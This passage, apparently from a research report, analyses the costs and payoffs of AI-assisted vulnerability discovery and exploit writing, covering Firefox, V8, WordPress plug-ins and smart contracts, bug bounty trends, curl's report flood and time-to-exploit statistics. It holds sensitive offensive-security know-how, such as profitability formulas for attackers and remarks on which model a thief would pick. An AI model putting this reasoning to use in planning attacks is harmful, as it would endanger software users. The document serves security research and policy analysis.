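Data on Firefox give a rough idea of how much work checking takes. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, according to The Hacker News (2026), so about one report in five led to an accepted vulnerability.

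Anthropic did not disclose what the search cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume it cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spends half an hour to two hours on each of the 112 reports, validation adds $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The total is $482 to $3,454 per accepted vulnerability. They call this a sensitivity check, and it shows that human time can easily cost more than the model.

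Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports, including the other 90, described genuine bugs, because a testing tool detects this type of memory error automatically. According to Anthropic, Mozilla had asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that might not affect security. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs. So the human work was mostly deciding which bugs mattered. An attacker has to make the same judgement, and a novice would have to trust the agent to make it.

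Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the list of flaws and asked it to write exploits for them. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of Firefox's protections.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. If the experiment had again cost $4,000, each exploit would have cost about $22, although a newer model may well cost more per attempt. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that almost all the successes relied on the same two bugs. It cites Anthropic's technical documentation, in which the success rate falls from 72.4% to 4.4% without those two. An exploit for one of the remaining bugs would then have cost about 16 times as much, or about $360.

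This is a good objection to treating 181 as a measure of general skill. The objection matters less to an attacker, who needs only one exploitable flaw and can let the agent try them all.

### How costs moved during 2026

Xint, a brand of the security company Theori, tried to measure the change directly by having seven publicly available models look for the same critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. In Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best of the older models ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. By July 2026 a model could find it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

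Testing every model on the same target makes the comparison between them fair, but it makes $4.24 a poor estimate of what a new flaw costs. Xint knew which bug it was looking for and could recognise when a model had found it. An attacker would also have to pay for searching code that contains nothing useful and for checking whatever the agent reported. Pesoli and colleagues argue that all tests that replay a known bug have this problem, because what matters in practice is how much a system searches before it reaches the right place unguided. The result also depends on luck. If the September model succeeds in one run out of five, the expected cost is $21.20, and half of the apparent improvement since July disappears. Xint sells AI vulnerability discovery, so it benefits from reports that attacks are cheap. Still, a model that takes minutes to find a bug that an earlier one failed to find in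 25 hours is probably better at finding bugs of that kind.

Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built a system in three days to find previously unknown flaws in WordPress plug-ins. The system read each plug-in's code, installed the plug-in and tested suspected flaws on the running site. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical zero-days, at an average cost of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*.

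The $20 is plausible as the cost of running the model. The researchers logged about 222 million tokens, which at Opus 4.6 prices would cost between $1,110 and $5,550, or roughly $4 to $19 per flaw. But they also checked every finding by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. At $100 to $250 an hour, that adds $50 to $250 per flaw. The total was therefore more like $70 to $270 per flaw, not counting the false alarms that reached a human or the three days of building.

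For comparison, Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) reports that the company paid human researchers $981,251 for 9,727 WordPress vulnerabilities, an average of $101. Many WordPress flaws were already cheap before agents arrived. The campaign adds speed, since 300 critical flaws in three days is far more than a small human team could manage.

Steven Yu of TrendAI cautions that the price depends on the quality of the code, which varies widely across WordPress. Help Net Security notes that many plug-ins are written by lone volunteers without security budgets. WordPress's core code gets much more scrutiny, but the company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in it for about $25 of computing, according to a newsletter from the security vendor Pixee (2026). The flaw lets an outsider run code on a site without logging in. The $25 may be another price known only in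 hindsight, like that of the $50 run.

For the hardest exploits, the clearest saving is in labour. The security company XBOW used agents to build a three-bug Chrome exploit chain in six days. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) estimates that before language models the job would have taken four people six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. At the hourly rates above, that is roughly $400,000 to $1.4 million. The estimate comes from an insider at a company that sells automated hacking tools. XBOW's staff also divided the work into narrow parallel searches, so the six days show what agents can do when experts direct them. An earlier XBOW submission had taken two months.

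Some of what an agent finds isn't uplift, because attackers could already find it with other tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's AI bug finder with its freely available fuzzer on V8 over six months. The AI found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, with a 25% overlap in the specific bugs. A separate experiment, designed to catch overlap that this comparison misses, estimated the overlap at about 60%. On either figure, many flaws could be found by only one of the two tools, but an attacker could have found a good part of the AI's bugs without any AI.

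These accounts seldom include failures. PentesterLab (2026) describes one, a test by Eddie Zhang in which an autonomous agent searched for almost 12 hours and missed an unpublished flaw in a network administration program. Pesoli and colleagues suspect that well-funded organisations publish their successes but not the campaigns that found little. Two of the three work at Bynario, a firm with its own AI bug-finding workflow, but their suspicion seems reasonable. If they are right, average costs are higher than the published ones.

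### Smart contracts, where an exploit has a visible price

None of these experiments shows what a flaw would earn. An attempt that costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields value *V* brings in *p* × *V* on average, so it is worth making when

*p* × *V* > *c*, or *V* > *c*/*p*

The break-even value is therefore the cost per success. *V* is guesswork for most software, but not for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold cryptocurrency. The code of many contracts is public, and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the money directly. Researchers can copy the blockchain to their own computers, run an exploit there and see how much it would have taken.

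Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes linked to Anthropic, built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models between them exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated takings. That total doesn't show whether such attacks would be profitable, because every contract was known to have a flaw.

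To estimate profit, the team scanned 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 of tradable funds. One pass with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two new flaws worth $3,694 together, a success rate of 0.07%. On average, a flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847 when exploited, for a profit of $109.

The profit margin is fragile because it depends on only two successes. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so the scan would have lost nearly $1,000 if GPT-5 had missed the smaller one. The profit also depended on timing, since the larger flaw could have yielded almost $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money. Both flaws were real, and four days after the agent found the smaller one, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

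Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, had earlier built A1, a system that lets a model write an exploit, run it against a copy of the blockchain and use the result to try again, up to five times. They tested six models twice each on 36 contracts that attackers had already exploited, for $335 in total. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. Together, the models exploited 26 of the contracts, for $9.33 million, but 92% of the money came from one contract.

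Their formula for expected profit adds two conditions to the simple one above:

profit per contract = *ρ* × *P* × *S* × *R* − *C*

Here *ρ* is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, *P* the chance of finishing before the opportunity closes, *S* the model's success rate on flawed contracts, *R* the average revenue (with each exploit capped at $20,000) and *C* the cost of analysing one contract. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, Gervais and Zhou calculate that attackers break even at an exploit value of $6,000 and defenders at $60,000. Dividing a cost of $3.59 by 0.1% and by a success rate of 54% to 63% gives $5,700 to $6,600, which matches the attackers' figure. Adding the $3 of overhead they use elsewhere to that cost nearly doubles the result. The tenfold gap would follow if a defender's reward were a tenth of what a thief could take.

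The paper is inconsistent about how common flaws must be for o3-pro to stay profitable when the analysis starts 30 days late. In the main text, flaws in 0.1% of contracts are enough, but a figure caption puts the minimum at 0.6%. The paper's formula supports the caption. Even with a delay of just seven days, the paper gives o3-pro a 21% chance of success on a flawed contract. If 0.1% of contracts are flawed and each success earns the maximum of $20,000, the average revenue is $4.20 per contract analyzed, which is less than the analysis costs.

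Later systems do better on past attacks. *EvoPoC* (2026) reports success rates above 78% with every model it tried and simulated takings of $86 million to $110 million. But spending more per attempt doesn't always bring more success. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 per case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. If we treat these scores as success rates, Opus succeeds 5.7 percentage points more often than DeepSeek and costs $4.08 more per contract. If one contract in a thousand is flawed, the extra spending pays off only when the average exploit is worth more than about $72,000, so a thief going after small contracts would choose DeepSeek.

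### Which targets become worth attacking

Most software has many users, and an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have had little reason to target obscure software.

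If an attack costs *D* up front and earns an average of *g* per installation, net of other costs, it is profitable when the number of installations exceeds *D*/*g*. The table uses two invented values of *g*.

| Up-front cost of the exploit | Installations needed at $5 each | Installations needed at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| $10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| $1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
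| $20 | 4 | 40 |

If an attacker could make $5 from each of 500 small websites that run the same plug-in, attacking it would be worth spending $1,000 but not $10,000. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect agents to make many such neglected systems worth attacking. They argue that agents need not be expert hackers, since attackers already accept frequent failure and a low cost per attempt makes even a low success rate profitable.

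This applies best to attackers who will take money from anyone. A spy who wants one ministry's files gains little from cheap access to 500 unrelated businesses. It also applies only if *g* is positive. If it costs $6 to attack a site and collect the proceeds, and the average site yields $5, the attack loses money however cheap it becomes to find flaws.

### What the model bill leaves out

A fuller version of the condition for one attempt would be

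*p* × *k* × *V* > *c* + *b* + *L*

where *k* is the share of the takings left after cashing out, *b* the cost of infrastructure and of staying hidden, and *L* the expected cost of legal trouble. *V* is now what an attacker could take before those expenses. In the SCONE-bench scan, the agent's profit was $218 on takings of $3,694. Losing 6% of the money while converting or laundering it would have wiped out the profit, as would other expenses of eight cents per contract scanned.

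That margin is for 2025 models, and costs have been falling. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the same scan cost 70% less, a thief could lose more than two thirds of the takings and still make a profit.

Laboratory success rates overstate an exploit's reliability, which affects *p*. An exploit that works once on a test machine may fail on another version of the program or crash the victim's computer. A failed attempt can also alert defenders and use up a zero-day that took weeks to find. Exploit brokers' customers pay for exploits that work repeatedly on fully protected devices without being detected. This is one reason the $2,000 figure for a Firefox exploit from a weakened test environment is not comparable with a broker's price.

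These costs also leave out some of the engineering. Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs it fixed for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, Mozilla got those results by connecting the model to testing infrastructure it had built over years, with automatic removal of duplicates and a team to handle the output. An attacker searching on that scale has to build something similar, though the three-day WordPress system suggests that easy targets require much less.

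Legal risk is harder to estimate in dollars, and it varies more from person to person than the other terms. A state hacker who stays in their own country can treat *L* as nearly zero. Even a small chance of prison could outweigh a few thousand dollars for somebody with a salaried job in a country that prosecutes computer crime. Agents do little to lower this risk, and an account with an AI company may leave a record.

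Attackers can also buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into. Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, reports data from the security vendor Flashpoint showing that the average underground price of such access fell from $1,427 to $439 in 2026. Rapid7 had seen asking prices rise in late 2025, so the figure depends on which listings a firm collects. But if $439 is about right, a criminal who wants to get into just one company has little reason to spend $482 to $3,454 on a confirmed flaw that still needs an exploit. An agent is the better buy when the same flaw gives access to many networks, or when nobody is selling access to the one the attacker wants.

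## Bug bounties and prize contests: what reports and payouts show

Most cost figures for agents come from the people who ran the experiments, many of whom sell AI tools. Bug bounties, which are rewards that software makers pay to people who report vulnerabilities to them, add an outside check because the makers have good reason to reject incorrect reports.

A full bounty record lists every report, who sent it, whether the maker accepted it, how severe the flaw was and what the maker paid. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software runs on billions of devices, has published unusually clear figures. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* by its lead developer (Stenberg, 2024). It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

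Bounty hunters do much the same work as an attacker looking for a way in. Nobody tells them where the flaws are, so they have to choose a target, search it and recognise a useful flaw. Tests that replay a known bug, such as Xint's, leave out most of this work. But hunters seldom have to evade a company's defenders or stay hidden after getting in, so we can learn very little from bounty records about the later stages of an attack.

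### Payouts in 2025 and 2026

Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025, up from $11.8 million for 660 researchers in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The total rose by 45% but the number of researchers by only 13%, so the average paid per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Agents may have helped each researcher find more flaws, but researchers may also have found more serious ones, or Google may have paid more for the same work. The totals are consistent with all three explanations.

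HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, has a broader record. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* lists about 84,900 valid reports and $81 million in payouts in the year to June 2025. The next edition, the *Security Research Report* (HackerOne, 2026), lists 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts. These increases of 9% and 10% seem small for a year in which AI models became much better at finding flaws.

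However, all of the year's growth appears to have come in the first half of 2026. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) reports payouts of over $47 million for that half, more than 25% above a year earlier. If this figure covers the same programmes as the annual totals, payouts in the second half of 2025 were about $42 million, slightly less than in the second half of 2024.

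A company's payouts also depend on its own policy. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also topped up rewards from the previous 30 days, so some researchers earned more for flaws they had already reported.

Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in November 2025, with bonuses that can take it above $5 million. It said new protections had made iPhone exploits harder to develop and that it wanted to encourage research despite the difficulty. So a higher reward can mean attacks have become harder.

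Bug bounty payouts can fall because flaws have become easier to find, so a fall in payouts doesn't necessarily mean that discovery has slowed. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid over $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, has paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne said AI-assisted research was expanding discovery and that the balance between finding and fixing flaws had to change. Projects that depended on the fund lost their rewards too, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

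### Reading report counts

The number of reports is not very informative without the share that are valid. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20% are valid. After agents arrive, it receives 3,000, of which 10% are valid. The number of valid findings has risen by half, from 200 to 300. But invalid reports have risen from 800 to 2,700, so reviewers may well feel that AI has produced only junk.

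At Bugcrowd, another large platform, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd's customers still received more reports of real flaws than before, unless the valid share of submissions fell below a quarter of its earlier level.

HackerOne's figures are more informative. Its April press release (HackerOne, 2026) reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. The share of critical and high-severity flaws rose from a historical 26–28% to 32%. These figures imply that confirmed flaws rose by about 76% and that serious ones roughly doubled. These increases are consistent with the 9% annual rise in valid reports only if the surge was concentrated around March, the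 record month, or if "valid" and "confirmed exploitable" mean different things. HackerOne published the figures to launch a service that sorts real flaws from false ones, so it had a reason to stress the surge.

The security company Wordfence runs a bounty programme for WordPress flaws and asks researchers whether they used AI. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), a Wordfence post, reports that the share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026, and that submissions had grown 453% since October. If the AI share in October was also 16%, reports without declared AI use more than doubled. Either many researchers did not mention their AI use or something else was also attracting reports. Researchers have no financial reason to lie, because Wordfence pays the same whether or not they used AI. The post does not say what share of reports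 Wordfence accepted.

### What happened at curl

Report quality can change quickly, as it did at the curl project. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, after months of AI-generated reports of invented flaws. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In May, the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

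At the old pace of six reports a month, a 15% confirmation rate meant about one real vulnerability a month. At thirty reports, the same rate would mean four or five. The number of vulnerabilities fixed continued to grow, from eight in curl's April release after seven weeks of work to 24 in its October release after six weeks, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 October 2026. Stenberg (2026) noted in *ignore the slop* that junk reports had practically disappeared since spring and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent.

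Ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent junk reports hoping for money. But AI models were also improving, and in March the project changed how it received reports, so we can't tell how much difference ending the bounty made. Reports of real flaws kept increasing even without a reward.

Few of those flaws would help an attacker. In May, Stenberg wrote that the last high-severity flaw in curl dated from October 2023. The next came in October 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg thought the conditions for this were extremely hard to meet in practice and expected most attempts to cause only a crash. Confirmed vulnerabilities had increased several-fold, but only one new high-severity flaw had been found in three years. Outsiders have audited curl for decades, so other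 software probably has more undiscovered serious flaws.

The curl project then asked Anthropic to scan its code regularly, and in November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in one report would have introduced the flaw described there. The 11% confirmation rate is lower than the one-in-five rate for Anthropic's Firefox reports, though curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

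The scanner found 41 real defects in curl, but its acceptance rate was low because it exaggerated how much most of them mattered. In 2025, low acceptance rates at curl were often due to reporters inventing flaws. Curl's maintainers can fix all 41 defects, but an attacker gets little from a bug with no security impact. An agent with the same skill could therefore help the maintainers much more than it would help someone trying to attack curl's users.

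### New rules hide some of the findings

Programmes have responded to the flood of reports with rules that restrict submissions. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of them. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw.

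In June 2026 Apple capped the number of reports each researcher can have open. Researchers who reach the undisclosed cap reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Bynario, which employs two of the researchers who proposed the cost model in the previous section, reached the cap. Its seven-person team said ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. The cap initially stopped Bynario from reporting a flaw in Screen Sharing that Apple later fixed. Apple says researchers "can easily request an increase" (9to5Mac, *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*).

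These rules make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. A month in which Apple's researchers hit their caps could look the same as one in which they ran out of flaws. In October 2026, curl moved low- and medium-severity reports from HackerOne to a public page. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so most reports will no longer go through HackerOne.

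These rules affect newcomers the most. Node.js began to require a minimum track record after it received more than 30 reports in a month, though newer researchers can still send a limited number. Sprague says that HackerOne now reviews reports from people with a good record first and that others wait longer. If agents gave unskilled people large uplift, you would expect a surge of capable novices, but these rules make such a surge especially hard to observe. Google's count of paid researchers includes only people who succeeded and doesn't show how many were new.

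### What novices, agents and experts have found

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes the clearest case of a novice finding a flaw. A CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience found one in six hours using two free AI models. Google's Gemini suggested WordPress plug-ins that manage files as targets. The reporter chose WPIDE, which is active on more than 40,000 sites, and followed the AI's instructions on where to look in the code without understanding many of the terms. An outside security company validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE.

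The validation makes this stronger evidence than a novice's own claim of success. The case also shows that AI can help someone decide where to search, which most laboratory tests don't measure because they supply the target. An agent that could search and test the plug-in on its own would have left the reporter even less to do.

But this was a single attempt, and a journalist who had found nothing might not have published an article about it. Otto also covers cybersecurity for a living and knew which kinds of software attackers had exploited before. The flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. A criminal would have to deceive an administrator at each site, so the flaw does not make all 40,000 installations easy to break into.

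An automated system has also topped a bounty leaderboard. XBOW, the company behind the six-day Chrome exploit chain, reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025 with its system, though staff reviewed the findings before submission. Rank depends on accumulated reputation, so an agent can climb by reporting many modest flaws. According to HackerOne's 2025 data, reported by SecurityBrief, autonomous agents submitted more than 560 valid reports and had a 49% success rate. Most of the flaws they could find were surface-level, and complex ones still required people. If these reports cover the same year as HackerOne's total of 84,900 valid reports, agents working alone produced less than 1% of them.

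That share is out of date, and it always understated AI's contribution, because many human researchers were already using AI. By 2026 experts were getting much more from it. The security company Calif.io said in May that it had used Mythos Preview to build a working exploit for the core of macOS on Apple's M5 chip in five days, according to 9to5Mac. A count of reports doesn't show how much AI helped the novice or the expert, because it would record each one's result as one more submission.

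### Scoring agents in dollars

Bounties also put a price on each flaw, which researchers can use to score agents. BountyBench, published in 2025 by Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, contains 40 real vulnerabilities from 25 systems, with bounties of $10 to $30,485. It tests whether agents can detect a flaw without a description, exploit a flaw from a description, and patch a flaw. A detection counts only if the agent's exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one, so agents get no credit for finding an unrelated bug.

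With up to three attempts per task on BountyBench, the best agent at detection found five of the 40 flaws (12.5%), worth $3,720 in bounties. A different agent exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given descriptions of them. Today's models would score higher, but the gap illustrates that much of the difficulty lies in finding a flaw. It also suggests that agents became useful to attackers working with n-days before they were much good at zero-days. Forecasters have since used BountyBench scores in risk models.

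The dollar values give more weight to flaws that software makers cared about, but they make the score depend heavily on a few tasks. In an early round of testing, three agents each detected two of the 40 flaws, and the bounties ranged from $1,025 to $2,400. Ranking the flaws by what a criminal could earn from them might give quite a different order, since a maker sets a bounty according to its own budget and priorities.

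Pwn2Own is a series of contests in which researchers break into fully patched products for cash prizes. Contestants have to show that their exploit works, while an ordinary bounty may reward a convincing report of a flaw. Pwn2Own prizes are therefore more comparable than bounties with what brokers offer. This table combines 2023 and 2024 figures from TrendAI, which runs the contests, with Crowdfense's 2024 price list.

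| Exploit | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense offer | Offer divided by prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full phone chain | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million | 20–47 |
| Browser chain | $85,000–200,000 | $1.5 million (desktop Chrome) | 8–18 |
| Home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 | 2–17 |
| Escape from a VMware virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 | 2–3 |
| Higher privileges on Windows | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 | 1–3 |

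TrendAI puts the ratio for home routers at 2 to 5, but its own prices are consistent with a ratio of up to 17. It attributes the gap between contests and brokers mainly to secrecy, because a product's maker gets to fix any flaw demonstrated at Pwn2Own. The organisers set prizes in advance, so the amounts don't show whether exploits are becoming easier to build. The number of teams that succeed against each product would be a better guide, especially if the teams disclosed how much of the work agents did.

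Apple's bounty now works more like a contest. Researchers can capture "target flags" built into its operating systems to prove how much control they have gained over a device, and the reward depends on that level of control. Apple also pays proportionally less for single components than for complete exploit chains. If Apple published how many people captured each flag, those figures would be a better measure of attackers' abilities than a count of reports.

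### Bounty hunters and criminals

Whether more people finding flaws leads to more attacks depends on what they do with them. Oyama and colleagues extend a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. If *n* researchers each search with effort *α*, *m* attackers each search with effort *μ*, and *s* = *n* + *m*, then the chance that a given attacker finds a flaw first is

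(*s* − 1) × *μ* / (*s* × [*n* × *α* + (*m* − 1) × *μ*])

If 20 researchers and five attackers all search equally hard, each has a 1 in 25 chance of finding a given flaw first, so the attackers find 20% of the flaws first. If agents double only the attackers' effort, that share rises to about 33%, but if they double everyone's effort, it stays at 20%. This is the same distinction between gross and net uplift, with bounty hunters as the defenders.

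Driving away half the researchers has almost the same effect as doubling the attackers' effort, since five attackers against ten researchers find 33% of the flaws first. Oyama and colleagues worry mainly about losing researchers this way, because anti-spam rules burden researchers but not attackers. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs the software maker nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find flaws first more often. As reviewing becomes more expensive, the saving from fewer reports offsets more of this loss and eventually exceeds it.

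Agents could undermine two of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only expert researchers look for severe flaws, but agents may allow non-experts to find some. It also assumes a fixed number of attackers, so nobody chooses between reporting a flaw and committing a crime. Oyama and colleagues defend the fixed number by arguing that underground prices are close enough to legitimate bounties that few attackers would gain by switching.

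A simple condition shows what could change that choice. Somebody who has already found a flaw does better financially by reporting it when

*a* × *B* + *R* > *h* × *S* − *L*

Here *B* is the bounty, *a* the chance of receiving it, *R* the value the finder places on reputation and staying honest, *S* the underground price, *h* the chance that a buyer pays, and *L* the expected cost of legal trouble. With an 80% chance of a $500 bounty and a 50% chance of a $2,000 sale, selling brings in $600 more on average than reporting. The finder will report the flaw only if *R* and *L* together are worth more than $600.

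The comparison leaves out the cost of searching because the finder has already incurred it. Lower search costs bring in more people but don't by themselves make any of them more likely to turn to crime. Agents could also change the decision by turning a flaw into a working exploit for somebody who couldn't have built one. If that raises the underground price from $2,000 to $10,000, *R* and *L* must together be worth more than $4,600 to keep the finder from selling. Ending the bounty would raise that threshold by $400.

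For established researchers, *R* seems to be large. Sridhar and Ng, cited by Oyama and colleagues, analysed over 3,800 months of HackerOne programme data and found that researchers respond only weakly to bounty amounts. They concluded that most have motives other than money. The steady flow of unpaid reports to curl fits this. But the people in those data had already chosen to report what they found. Newcomers who find flaws with agents have less reputation to protect and, under the new rules, may wait longer to be paid.

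## Time-to-exploit: how fast disclosed flaws are attacked

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. Time-to-exploit measures how quickly attackers use flaws, whereas bounty records show how often people find them. An agent that can turn a patch into a working exploit should shorten this time. Published averages have fallen a lot, but most of the drop came before agents could do this, and an average can fall even if no attacker gets faster.

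### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a software maker releases a patch on 1 March, the CVE follows on 5 March, the first attack comes on 10 March and somebody publishes an exploit on 12 March. Time-to-exploit is nine days counted from the patch, five from the CVE and minus two from the public exploit.

Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the day a patch is released and uses the same date to separate zero-days from n-days (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum). VulnCheck, which keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws, measures from the day the CVE is published. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) uses that date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of a flaw, but warns that a flaw attacked that day isn't necessarily a zero-day, since a patch may already exist.

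Mandiant found no consistent link between the release date of a public exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. This makes the date a less useful starting point for measuring how quickly unskilled attackers act, even though they depend on other people's code. AI has also made the date less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's reviewers reject many of the code repositories they check because they contain no exploit.

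The end date varies too. Some researchers use the date of the first known attack, and others use the date an official catalogue lists the flaw as exploited, which can be much later.

### What the figures show

Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports a mean of minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. Of the 70-day fall, 58 days came by 2023, when language models were of little use for developing exploits. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

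VulnCheck's figures have changed much less. Of the 884 flaws it first recorded as exploited in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% on or before the day the CVE appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) calls this an acceleration, but Garrity called the overall timing "highly consistent" with 2024. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from CVE to exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80.

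A median that falls by a third sounds like faster attackers, but the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggest otherwise.

| Delay after CVE publication | Flaws first exploited in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or attacked earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
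| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

Attackers had used 38% of the flaws within a month of disclosure in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so early attacks were about as common as before. The median time to exploit fell largely because very old flaws made up a smaller share of the total. Excluding flaws more than two years old, the median is roughly a month in both periods.

The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026), and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5 (Rapid7, *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*, 2026). The mean is several times the median because a few flaws take much longer to be listed. Both figures could also fall if CISA updated its catalogue faster.

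For the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 reported that exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and within a week in 71% of cases (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures cover only 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, 34 of which attackers could exploit without a password or any action by the victim. VulnCheck's median is far longer because it includes less attractive flaws and ones that attackers ignored for years.

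### How many flaws attackers use

As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most disclosed flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reports that "barely 1%" of disclosed vulnerabilities were exploited in 2025. About 48% of the 884 newly exploited flaws had 2025 CVE numbers. That is roughly 420 flaws, or about 0.9% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year.

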